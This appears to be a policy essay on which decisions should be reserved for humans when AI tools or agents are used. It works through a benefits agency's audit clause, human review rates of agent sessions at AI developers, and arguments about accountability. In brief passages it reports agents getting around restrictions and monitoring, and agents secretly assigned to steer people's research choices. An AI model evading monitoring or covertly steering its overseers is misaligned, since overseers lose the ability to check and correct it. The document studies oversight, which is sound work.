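Paragraph 1 covers the decisions that harm claimants most. It includes repayment because someone who has to return two years of mistaken payments may be as badly off as someone whose claim the agency refused. It doesn't reserve awards for people to decide, although the agency would need a legal basis under the GDPR before letting software make them.

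Paragraph 2 is the most expensive part. If it adds 20 minutes to each of the 16,000 yearly claims, caseworkers will need about 5,300 more hours a year, or roughly three full-time posts. The agency would get some of that time back because the tool finds the relevant pages in the records. It could also count how often caseworkers change their own rating after seeing the tool's.

The thresholds in paragraph 5 are judgements, and the agency should consult claimants about them. With 100 flawed proposals, caseworkers who catch 70 per cent of errors on average have only about a 2 per cent chance of catching the 80 needed to pass, while those who average 90 per cent will almost certainly pass.

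### How an auditor could check it

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, has proposed similar checks for AI developers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) are concerned that these companies are handing more of their own research to AI agents. Anthropic says its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that agents did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the output. People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but it is unclear which of these decisions the companies will always leave to people.

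Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose, to government or in published reports, a list of the decisions they reserve for people. The list might include starting a large training run, deploying a model inside the company, or shutting down agents. The benefits agency's clause is a list of this kind. An auditor would compare it with the software's permissions and then, in a test copy of the system, try to make the software do what the clause forbids. If the software can send a refusal letter in the test copy, the written limit has failed, even if no claimant has received one.

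A list of decisions reserved for humans can't show whether the people making them think for themselves. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest planting flawed proposals and counting how many of them people override. American airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners check.

If the agency monitored only how often caseworkers override the tool, the figure would be hard to interpret. Suppose the tool correctly rates all 6,000 ineligible claimants as ineligible but also wrongly rates 570 eligible ones as ineligible, making 6,570 proposed refusals. Caseworkers correct 190 of the errors, so they override 2.9 per cent of the proposed refusals. An auditor who saw only that percentage couldn't tell whether they had caught every error of an excellent tool or a third of the errors of a worse one. With planted proposals, the auditor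 knows the right answers and can measure how often caseworkers catch errors. If they override 33 of 100 flawed planted proposals, the true rate at which they catch such errors is plausibly between 25 and 43 per cent, far below the clause's requirement.

The test includes sound proposals as well as flawed ones because a caseworker who rejected everything would override every flawed proposal. The flaws also have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. Almost everyone will notice a planted file with the wrong claimant's name on it, so a better test would use medical records from a good month of a fluctuating illness. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The auditor could compare the result with a sample of real refusals, which other caseworkers would decide again without seeing the tool's proposal.

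The third proposal is to report every case in which an agent took a reserved decision. At the agency, each refusal should have a caseworker's login, a level of disability recorded before the agent's proposal appeared, and written reasons. An auditor can search for refusals that lack any of these and compare them with the agency's record of breaches. Agents have sometimes got around restrictions and monitoring, so an empty record doesn't by itself show that there were no breaches.

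These checks are easier to disguise at a benefits agency than at a frontier developer. The agency takes thousands of similar decisions a year, so 200 fictitious claims can go unnoticed. A developer may release only a few major models a year, and its chief executive would probably recognise a fictitious release. Planted proposals would work better at a developer for more frequent decisions, such as giving an agent more computing power.

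### How much agent activity people review

Pistillo and colleagues estimate, from voluntary reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, that less than 0.01 per cent of AI agents' activity at the two companies reaches a person responsible for safety review.

For OpenAI, they used *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* (March 2026), which implies that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions went to people for review. The estimate for Anthropic takes more steps. Anthropic has reported that automated monitors flag one or two sessions in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. The total must therefore be between 50 and 100 million sessions a week. According to Anthropic's August risk report, people read about 50 of them:

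50 / 100,000,000 = 0.00005 per cent

50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001 per cent

That is between one session in two million and one in a million. The accuracy of this result depends on the flag rate, because Anthropic doesn't publish the total, and the figures cover only its most-used internal platform. OpenAI's monitoring covers most of the settings in which its models work. The companies also count slightly different things, so the two estimates don't show which of them reviews more. Apollo tests monitoring systems for both companies, so it has some interest in stricter checks.

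The figures also leave out people who read agents' work for other reasons, such as engineers checking code before using it, so they do not show that 99.99 per cent of what the agents produce goes unread. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests that people there still read a good deal of it.

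Reviewing only a tiny share of sessions need not be a problem if the monitors pass on the right ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 flagged sessions in a week were dangerous. Reviewers who picked 50 at random would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing any of them (1 − 0.99^50). Anthropic instead uses automated filters and AI summaries to narrow down the flagged sessions before human review. But Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic hasn't extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. They found no published test of the human reviewers at either company.

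Review also takes time to have an effect. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A reserved decision avoids this delay because the agent can't go ahead until someone approves.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Approval is useful only if the person might say no. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Anthropic researchers in which AI agents advised people on research decisions. The researchers had secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. How much the agents influenced these choices depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. Still, the result is worrying for any system in which software prepares the options and a person picks one,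 which is how the benefits tool works without paragraph 2 of the clause.

Experience does not reliably protect people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. With the software, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers. Six is a small group, and the software may help less skilled readers, so the result doesn't show that it makes screening worse overall. But it suggests that the agency shouldn't assume its best caseworkers are immune, especially for difficult files.

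The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which researchers gave property listings with altered asking prices to estate agents who had seven to nine years of experience on average. The altered prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as those of undergraduates, but the students admitted it while most of the agents denied it. If caseworkers are similar, an auditor will learn very little by asking them whether they judge each claim independently. This is a good reason to plant proposals instead of relying on interviews, and it fits with the EU rights agency's finding that organisations rarely test their own precautions.

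Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If two caseworkers each independently catch a third of the errors, together they catch 56 per cent (1 − (2/3)^2). But both may defer to the tool, and if the second can see that the first has approved the proposal, the second may defer to the first as well. The AI Act sensibly requires two people to confirm biometric matches separately.

Training may help too. In January 2026, IMDA recommended that organisations teach reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and regularly audit whether oversight is effective. The May version of its recommendations adds monitoring of how quickly reviewers respond. A caseworker who approves a refusal 90 seconds after opening a 60-page medical file can't have read it. A long response time is weaker evidence that the caseworker did read the file, because it may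 have been open while they were doing something else.

Reviewers also need enough time. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or error, and the same applies to how many files one person can review. If the agency has ten caseworkers, each handles 1,600 claims a year, or about seven a day, with roughly an hour for each. If the agency cuts the number to four after buying the tool, each caseworker has 18 claims a day and about 25 minutes for each, including time to record an independent rating. The clause would still reserve every refusal for a person, but that person would be much less likely to notice a mistake. The agency should therefore add a maximum caseload to the clause, and set it by testing how many planted errors caseworkers catch at different workloads.

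## Arguments for and against putting such limits in risk assessments

The benefits agency's clause would require about three extra full-time posts, and it would stay in force even if the tool became more accurate than the caseworkers. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about whether rules like this make sense. Many of their arguments concern machines in general, and some give no reason to write a limit into a particular system's assessment.

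### Repairing a system or declining to use it

Risk regulation usually tries to repair a technology so that people can use it, and seldom asks whether they should use it at all. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), calls this habit "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. The observation supports the following case for delegation limits, although Kaminski doesn't draw the conclusion in this form:

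1. An assessor looks for ways to make a system's risks acceptable.
2. Some uses are wrong however well the system works.
3. A procedure designed for repair will usually miss those uses.
4. The assessor should therefore ask separately which decisions the system may never take.

Critics can dispute the first premise by arguing that an assessor is already free to conclude "do not deploy". Under Article 9 a provider may not sell a system whose residual risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI shelved a model after it did badly in tests. Kaminski concedes that American regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors start from a ban and lift it only for products they consider safe enough. The tendency to repair AI systems rather than reject them therefore comes from how legislators have written AI laws, and they could write them differently.

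But an assessor can reject a system only on grounds that the assessment covers. If the provider cut the benefits tool's errors from 570 to 5, the residual risk would look very low, but the table of risks would still have no row for the objection that software shouldn't take away a sick person's income at all. An agency that assesses a tool after signing the contract also has a strong reason to find precautions that let it go ahead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US federal body on administrative procedure, Karanicolas (2024) warns that the value of assessments depends heavily on the spirit in which agencies apply them. A written limit also depends on that spirit, but somewhat less.

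The second premise needs support from elsewhere, since Kaminski doesn't say which uses are wrong. But Kaminski gives another reason to write limits down that holds even if no use is wrong in itself. Experts sometimes present a policy choice as a technical finding, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade". For example, American food regulators once converted the results of animal studies on carcinogens to humans using a factor of 100, which came more from intuition than from science. The entry "Residual risk: acceptable" can similarly hide the agency's choice to let software refuse claims. If the assessor has to write "the software may refuse claims", claimants and legislators can see the choice and object to it.

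### Evaluations and values

The philosopher Scott Robbins offers a general answer to the question of which uses are wrong. Robbins (2023), in *What Machines Shouldn't Do*, the summary of a talk, argues roughly as follows:

1. An evaluative output, such as "good essay" or "dangerous prisoner", says how the world ought to be as well as how it is.
2. Nobody can test whether such an output is correct.
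3. People therefore have to judge it by the considerations behind it, which opaque AI systems can't supply.
4. Nobody should delegate a decision that they can check in neither way.
5. Machines should therefore produce only descriptive outputs.

On this view, the benefits tool may report that a claimant can walk 50 metres, but it must not call the claimant fit for work. The later article, *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), adds that machines lack the moral agency to evaluate anything and should not be in a position to change people's values.

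The line between description and evaluation is easy to get around. A tool that gives a prisoner a 30 per cent chance of reconviction only makes a prediction, but if the prison releases anyone below 25 per cent, that prediction determines whether the prisoner is released. Robbins could reply that people chose the 25 per cent threshold and can be asked to defend it. That is a gain, though no person decides the individual prisoner's case.

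The claim that nobody can test an evaluation is also too strong. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) distinguishes decisions under clear standards, such as which horse to bet on, from decisions under fuzzy ones. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are incorrect, but colleagues can examine the reasons for each grade. Moor thought people could judge a computer in the same way. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain which of its rules it had used. In an early trial, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. Robbins can answer that agreement with experts shows only that a machine has copied their values, but schools also check new teachers by comparing their marks with those of experienced colleagues.

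Robbins's premise about reasons was stronger when few systems could give any. A language model will now write a fluent justification for any grade, and the remaining worry is that its stated reasons aren't the ones that produced the grade. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that conscientious judges have the same problem. Imagine a judge who is exactly torn between two legal theories, when the case is obvious under each but the answers are opposite. The judge may rationally flip a coin, but can't admit it in the written opinion, because a coin toss is the wrong basis for the ruling under both theories. The opinion will therefore give reasons other than the one that settled the case. Few benefit claims are like this, and a caseworker can usually say which medical record was decisive. But Cox's example shows that even honest people don't always give the real reasons for their decisions.

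Moor accepted only one permanent limit, that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values or their order of priority. He thought this would restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that the limit is impossible to keep, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. In the benefits example, the agency can decide how many wrongful payments it would accept to avoid one wrongful refusal, but the tool still has to settle many smaller trade-offs, such as how much one bad month counts against five good ones. If Johnson is right, a ban on value judgements by the tool would either forbid almost everything or have no effect. A limit on particular acts, such as refusing a claim, avoids this difficulty.

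These objections weaken Robbins's worry about changing values least. If one program marked every school-leaving essay in a country, teachers would learn which essays got high marks and teach students to write them. After ten years, a "good essay" might just mean one that the program would mark highly. Comparing its marks with those of human markers wouldn't reveal the change, because the markers would have learned from the same essays. This is a good reason to limit systems that a whole country uses, but a poor reason to limit a tool in a single school.

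### Who answers for the decision

Another argument concerns who is responsible for a decision, whatever the machine's abilities. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that it makes sense to resent a person who punches you, but not a cat that bites you. Computers are like the cat in this respect, so if one makes an original decision, nobody is responsible for it. Formosa and Ryan argue that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents, but a machine with good moral skills would still be hard to dismiss or punish in a way that mattered to its victims.

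Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, apply this idea to government. They describe a "non-delegable core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision of this kind is legitimate only if an identifiable person answers for it, someone whom others can overrule, sanction or remove.
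2. Software can't answer for a decision in this sense, however accurate it is.
3. Someone who wrote the rules, or who supervises from a distance, doesn't answer for the particular decision.
4. A person must therefore take part in the act of deciding.

One objection to the second premise is that software can be more consistent than a group of officials, and easier to inspect and contest. Engin and colleagues concede this, but reply that these advantages improve what the system does without settling who is responsible for it. They also reject using a second AI system as overseer, because the chain of responsibility would still not end with a person.

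The third premise is the weakest. Ministers have long answered for thousands of decisions by officials they have never met, so it isn't obvious why they couldn't answer for software. Engin and colleagues reply that rules written beforehand are inadequate for decisions in the core, so whoever wrote the rules hasn't really made the decision. This is convincing when a claimant has a rare illness that no rule foresaw, but much less convincing when the decision is to impose a fixed fine for a late tax return, which is an exercise of coercive power but requires no judgment. They therefore define the core more broadly than their argument supports, and they leave its boundary in each field to later work.

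They cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme in which the government gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case shows that automation can obscure responsibility. It is weaker evidence that human reviewers would have stopped the scheme, because officials can apply an unlawful method too.

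Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that when an insurer denies someone a life-saving treatment, that person deserves a human who appreciates what is at stake, makes the decision and communicates it, even if experts would agree that the AI system's answer was correct. Susienka limits the claim to high-stakes decisions within relationships that carry duties of care, such as those between judges and defendants or doctors and patients. A sick claimant might reasonably prefer a correct answer in two months to a considerate one in five months. But some people would prefer to wait, and an assessment that counts only errors and delays leaves out what matters to them.

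### The better decision

Cox describes the main argument against such limits, which draws on the legal scholars Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese. On this view, people who demand a human decision really want accuracy, equal treatment and respect. Machines may sometimes provide more of these than officials do, because officials are biased too, can treat a claimant as a number, and often keep people waiting. So people can claim a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

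Opponents point to cases like that of Tammy Dobbs, an American whose medical assistance was wrongly halved because an algorithm ignored one of her health conditions. Huq's answer is roughly that correcting the algorithm does more good in the long run than reviewing individual decisions. A correction would also help people with the same condition who never complained.

Cox's own objection is that this argument depends on people knowing what "better" means. The benefits agency may not know whether to judge an illness that comes and goes by a claimant's average days or her worst ones. Suppose its officials are 90 per cent confident that average days are the right test, and they are assessing a claimant who copes on an average day but can't feed herself on a bad one. Paying her is a minor mistake if average days are the right test, with a harm of 1, while refusing her is a grave mistake if worst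 days are, with a harm of 50.

- Expected cost of refusing: 0.1 × 50 = 5
- Expected cost of paying: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Software with the average-day test built in will refuse to pay her, even though paying her is wiser given the officials' own doubts. As Cox notes, real moral theories often share no common scale, so people usually can't do this sum exactly. But the example shows why choosing the most plausible rule and applying it to everyone can be a mistake.

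Cox's objection has limits. It mainly concerns judges, who have discretion, whereas a caseworker whose handbook requires the average-day test would refuse the claimant just as the software does. Programmers could also have the tool refer every claim for which the two tests give different results to a person, which would itself reserve those decisions for people. The objection doesn't apply where the standard is clear, such as whether a form arrived before the deadline, because there is no doubt about what "better" means.

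Even where everyone agrees on what counts as better, the argument rules out fewer limits than it seems to. Suppose the tool improves until it wrongly rates only 100 of the 10,000 eligible claimants as ineligible, while caseworkers deciding alone would wrongly refuse 300. The agency could let the tool award benefits by itself but allow only a caseworker to refuse them. An eligible person would then be refused only if both the tool and the caseworker made a mistake.

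| Who decides | Eligible people wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide every claim | 300 |
| The tool decides every claim | 100 |
| The tool may award, but only a caseworker may refuse | About 67, if caseworkers catch a third of its errors |

Under the third arrangement, if caseworkers also overturn 2 per cent of the tool's 6,000 correct refusals, the agency will pay 120 people who don't qualify. It would also have to mix some likely awards into the caseworkers' files, because otherwise caseworkers would know that the tool had proposed a refusal in every case they saw. But claimants would get a human decision where they most need one, and fewer would be wrongly refused than if the tool decided alone.

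### Fading review and empty signatures

Some supporters of limits argue less from principle than from what happens over time. They say that people defer more to a system as it improves, that each reduction in human review looks harmless by itself, and that by the time the harm is obvious the organisation no longer has the staff or skill to decide without the system. They conclude that the organisation should settle in advance which decisions it will not delegate. Engin and colleagues call the growing deference the accountability-capability paradox, because better performance leaves people less able to second-guess a system and puts them under more pressure to accept its answers.

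To illustrate the second premise, suppose the agency gives caseworkers an hour for each file and cuts that time by a fifth every year. After five years, they will have about 20 minutes. If each cut adds 20 wrongful refusals a year, five successive assessors could each call the increase negligible, although together the cuts would add 100 a year. An assessor could prevent this without a delegation limit by comparing each year with the first. But that comparison needs people who still decide claims as they did at the start, and the agency may have let them go.

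One reply to the premise about deference is that it is sensible to defer to a better judge. Moor imagined computers that drive more safely than people, and accident rates that soar whenever a person takes over. He argued that there would then be good moral reasons not to let people override the computer. This seems right for driving, where a person has seconds to act and the results are easy to count. It is less persuasive for disability claims, where a caseworker has time to telephone the claimant and may learn something that isn't in the file.

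Opponents of limits cite the same evidence about reviewers to argue that when a decision is reserved for people, they may just sign off on the machine's choice. Susienka gives the example of COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its makers didn't intend courts to rely on it alone, but courts often have. Karanicolas likewise considers simply putting a person in the loop unsatisfactory. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the limit adds delay and lets the agency blame junior staff.

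This objection is a good one against limits that nobody tests, but it has less force against the agency's clause, which includes independent ratings and planted errors. If the agency can't afford those safeguards, and the law allows software to decide claims, it would do better to admit that the software decides and spend the money on appeals. Claimants who are refused would then at least know that they need to challenge a decision made by software.

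### Limits that go out of date

A rule that no software may refuse a claim could make sense in 2028 and harm claimants in 2035. Moor anticipated this problem when he rejected three plausible maxims: that computers should never make decisions people want to make, decisions people make better, or decisions people cannot override. Each fails in some situation. A computer might save lives by diagnosing patients better than doctors who enjoy diagnosis, and a machine less competent than people might still be the right choice for dangerous or very dull work. He concluded that people should judge each use by its results. Engin and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

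The argument works against limits that are justified by a system's poor performance. If a limit exists because a person must be accountable for each refusal, greater accuracy doesn't remove that reason, but it does increase the harm of keeping the limit. With the improved tool, having caseworkers decide every claim would lead to 200 more wrongful refusals a year than letting the tool decide alone. An assessor who proposes a limit should therefore record the reason for it and estimate the harm it would cause, and update the estimate whenever the system changes.

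### Who should draw the line

Another objection is that legislators should set the limits and assessors should only apply them. On this view, what software may do to people is a political choice, like the level of acceptable risk, and assessors are not elected. Susienka likewise wants public deliberation to settle which decisions must be left to humans.

But the objection doesn't distinguish between adding a limit and removing one. An assessor has no authority to give software a decision that the law reserves for people. Where the law is silent, an agency that lets only its caseworkers refuse claims is declining to hand over a power it already has. It doesn't need an election to do that, though it should consult claimants, who will bear any delay.

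Legislators also can't list every decision in advance. The AI Act bans nine practices, and thousands of decisions fall outside them. The law could set a minimum list of decisions reserved for humans and require every high-risk assessment to state which others the organisation reserves, and why. If the law only invited assessors to consider the question, the organisations that most needed to think about it would give vague answers.

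### Four decisions

The arguments carry different weight depending on whether anyone can tell later that a decision was wrong, and whether they can put it right.

| Decision | Can people check it later? | Can they correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a disability benefit | Partly, if other caseworkers decide the claim again | Yes, but often months later |
| Grading an exam | Yes for multiple choice, and by comparing markers for essays | Usually, by marking it again |
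| Releasing a prisoner | Mostly only for those released | Often not |
| Releasing a frontier model | Rarely, because there are few such decisions | Not if the developer has published the weights |

For disability benefits, a one-sided limit, which reserves only refusals for people, meets most of the objections. Only refusals harm claimants, so software can still speed up the other decisions. The case against this limit would be strong only if caseworkers caught almost none of the tool's errors, or if possible refusals waited so long for review that people with good claims went without money for months.

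Exam grading is the best candidate for delegation. Robbins would object to software that marks essays, because a grade is an evaluation. Engin and colleagues might not, since an ordinary test involves neither coercion nor irreversible loss. If two teachers' marks for the same essay differ by six points on average, and the software's differ from each teacher's by five, a pupil has little reason to complain. A final exam that decides who enters medical school is different. A school board could let software mark it but require a teacher to re-mark every fail without seeing the software's mark, and have people mark a sample each year so that they still set the standard.

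A one-sided limit doesn't work for prisoners, because wrongful detention and wrongful release can both ruin lives. It is also hard to show that software makes better decisions than people do. If a parole board releases 400 of 1,000 prisoners and 80 of them reoffend, the board knows its error rate for those 400, but not how many of the other 600 would have reoffended if released. If a tool then recommends releasing 100 of those 600, nobody can use the records to prove that the recommendation is right.

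The calculation also requires value judgments. Critics of COMPAS found that it more often wrongly labelled Black people as likely to reoffend, and more often wrongly labelled white people as unlikely to. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka observes that much depends on the definition of fairness. Cox cites research showing that, outside special cases, neither a person nor a machine can satisfy several common definitions at once. There is therefore a good case for limiting the tool's role by having a public body choose the definition and a judge or board decide each case. The main argument against leaving each case to a judge is that judges make serious mistakes too, which is a good reason to let them see a prediction after they have formed their own view.

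A limit that only required a person to approve each release of a frontier model would change very little. Such a limit seems easy to justify, since people at the leading developers still make this decision, few would want a model to approve its successor, and no long record of past decisions exists to show that a machine would decide better. But if AI agents design the tests, run them and summarise the results, the executive who approves the release may be choosing between options that agents have prepared. A more useful limit would require people to choose the tests and decide which failures must be reported to the approver.

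This case also gives the strongest support to those who want legislators to set the limit. The executive answers mainly to the company and its investors, while the danger falls on everyone. Engin and colleagues argue that no private company, however capable, can legitimately exercise certain governing functions. They don't say whether approving a dangerous model is one of them, but if it is, a human decision inside the company isn't enough.

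### What people want to delegate

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked Americans on an online work platform how much of a task they would hand to AI. Each person considered one of 100 tasks and chose one of four levels, ranging from no AI help (1) to full automation (4). The most popular choice was level 2, in which a person leads and AI assists. None of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more, the researchers' threshold for an overall preference for full automation.

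These averages are rough because each version of the survey had only about five answers per task. For a task with five answers to reach 3.5, at least three people had to choose full automation. People also disagreed a great deal about the same tasks, and two of the tasks they disagreed on most were cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. The general preference for human leadership is fairly clear, but the survey can't show which decisions the public would reserve for humans.

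Willingness to delegate was most closely linked to trust in the AI's ability and in its alignment with the person's values. The survey found no statistically significant link with the risk of the task, but the answers varied so much that it could have missed one. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT appeared, and more than a billion people now use AI. If trust has grown with use, people might answer quite differently today. Legislators therefore have reason to ask again before they make a limit permanent, and to ask people whom such decisions affect, such as benefit claimants.

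### Where the sides part, and some compromises

Some of these disagreements would remain even if the benefits tool never made a mistake. The argument about fading review would be much weaker, since reviewers would have no mistakes to catch. Someone who believes in a right to the better decision would let the tool refuse claims. Engin and colleagues would still want a person who answers for each refusal, and Susienka would want one who understands what it means to the claimant. Robbins would deny that anyone could know the tool was always right about who is fit for work. Better testing will not settle these differences, because they concern what the state owes people besides a correct result.

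Real tools make mistakes, so in practice the two sides also disagree about who has to prove what while the evidence is incomplete. They have more room to compromise on this, and one way is to make limits expire. A rule that only teachers may mark essays could lapse after three years unless the school board renewed it with reasons. For more serious decisions, it makes more sense for the permission to use software to expire, because a missed review then leaves the decisions to people rather than software. The agency could let software refuse one simple type of claim for two years, after which caseworkers would take over again unless the agency showed that the arrangement had worked.

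A limit can also include the conditions for lifting it. The agency might promise to reconsider its limit once tests showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that the tool wrongly rates fewer than 1.5 per cent of eligible claimants as ineligible, half the rate at which caseworkers wrongly refuse them. If the tool made 30 such errors in 3,000 test claims, the agency could be confident that the true rate was below about 1.4 per cent, which would meet the condition. If 500 of those claims came from people with fluctuating conditions and included 5 of the errors, the observed rate for that group would also be 1 per cent, but with so few claims the agency could only be confident that the true rate was below about 2.1 per cent. The limit would then stay in place for that group until a larger test showed that its rate was also below 1.5 per cent.

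Evidence of this kind doesn't justify lifting a limit that rests on accountability or respect. The agency should label such a limit with the reason for it and change it only after a public decision, so that nobody later drops it because of a good test result.

Whichever limits it chooses, the agency needs to remain able to return to human decisions. It could have caseworkers decide a random 800 of its 16,000 yearly claims without the tool, which would keep them in practice and let the agency keep measuring how well people do the job.
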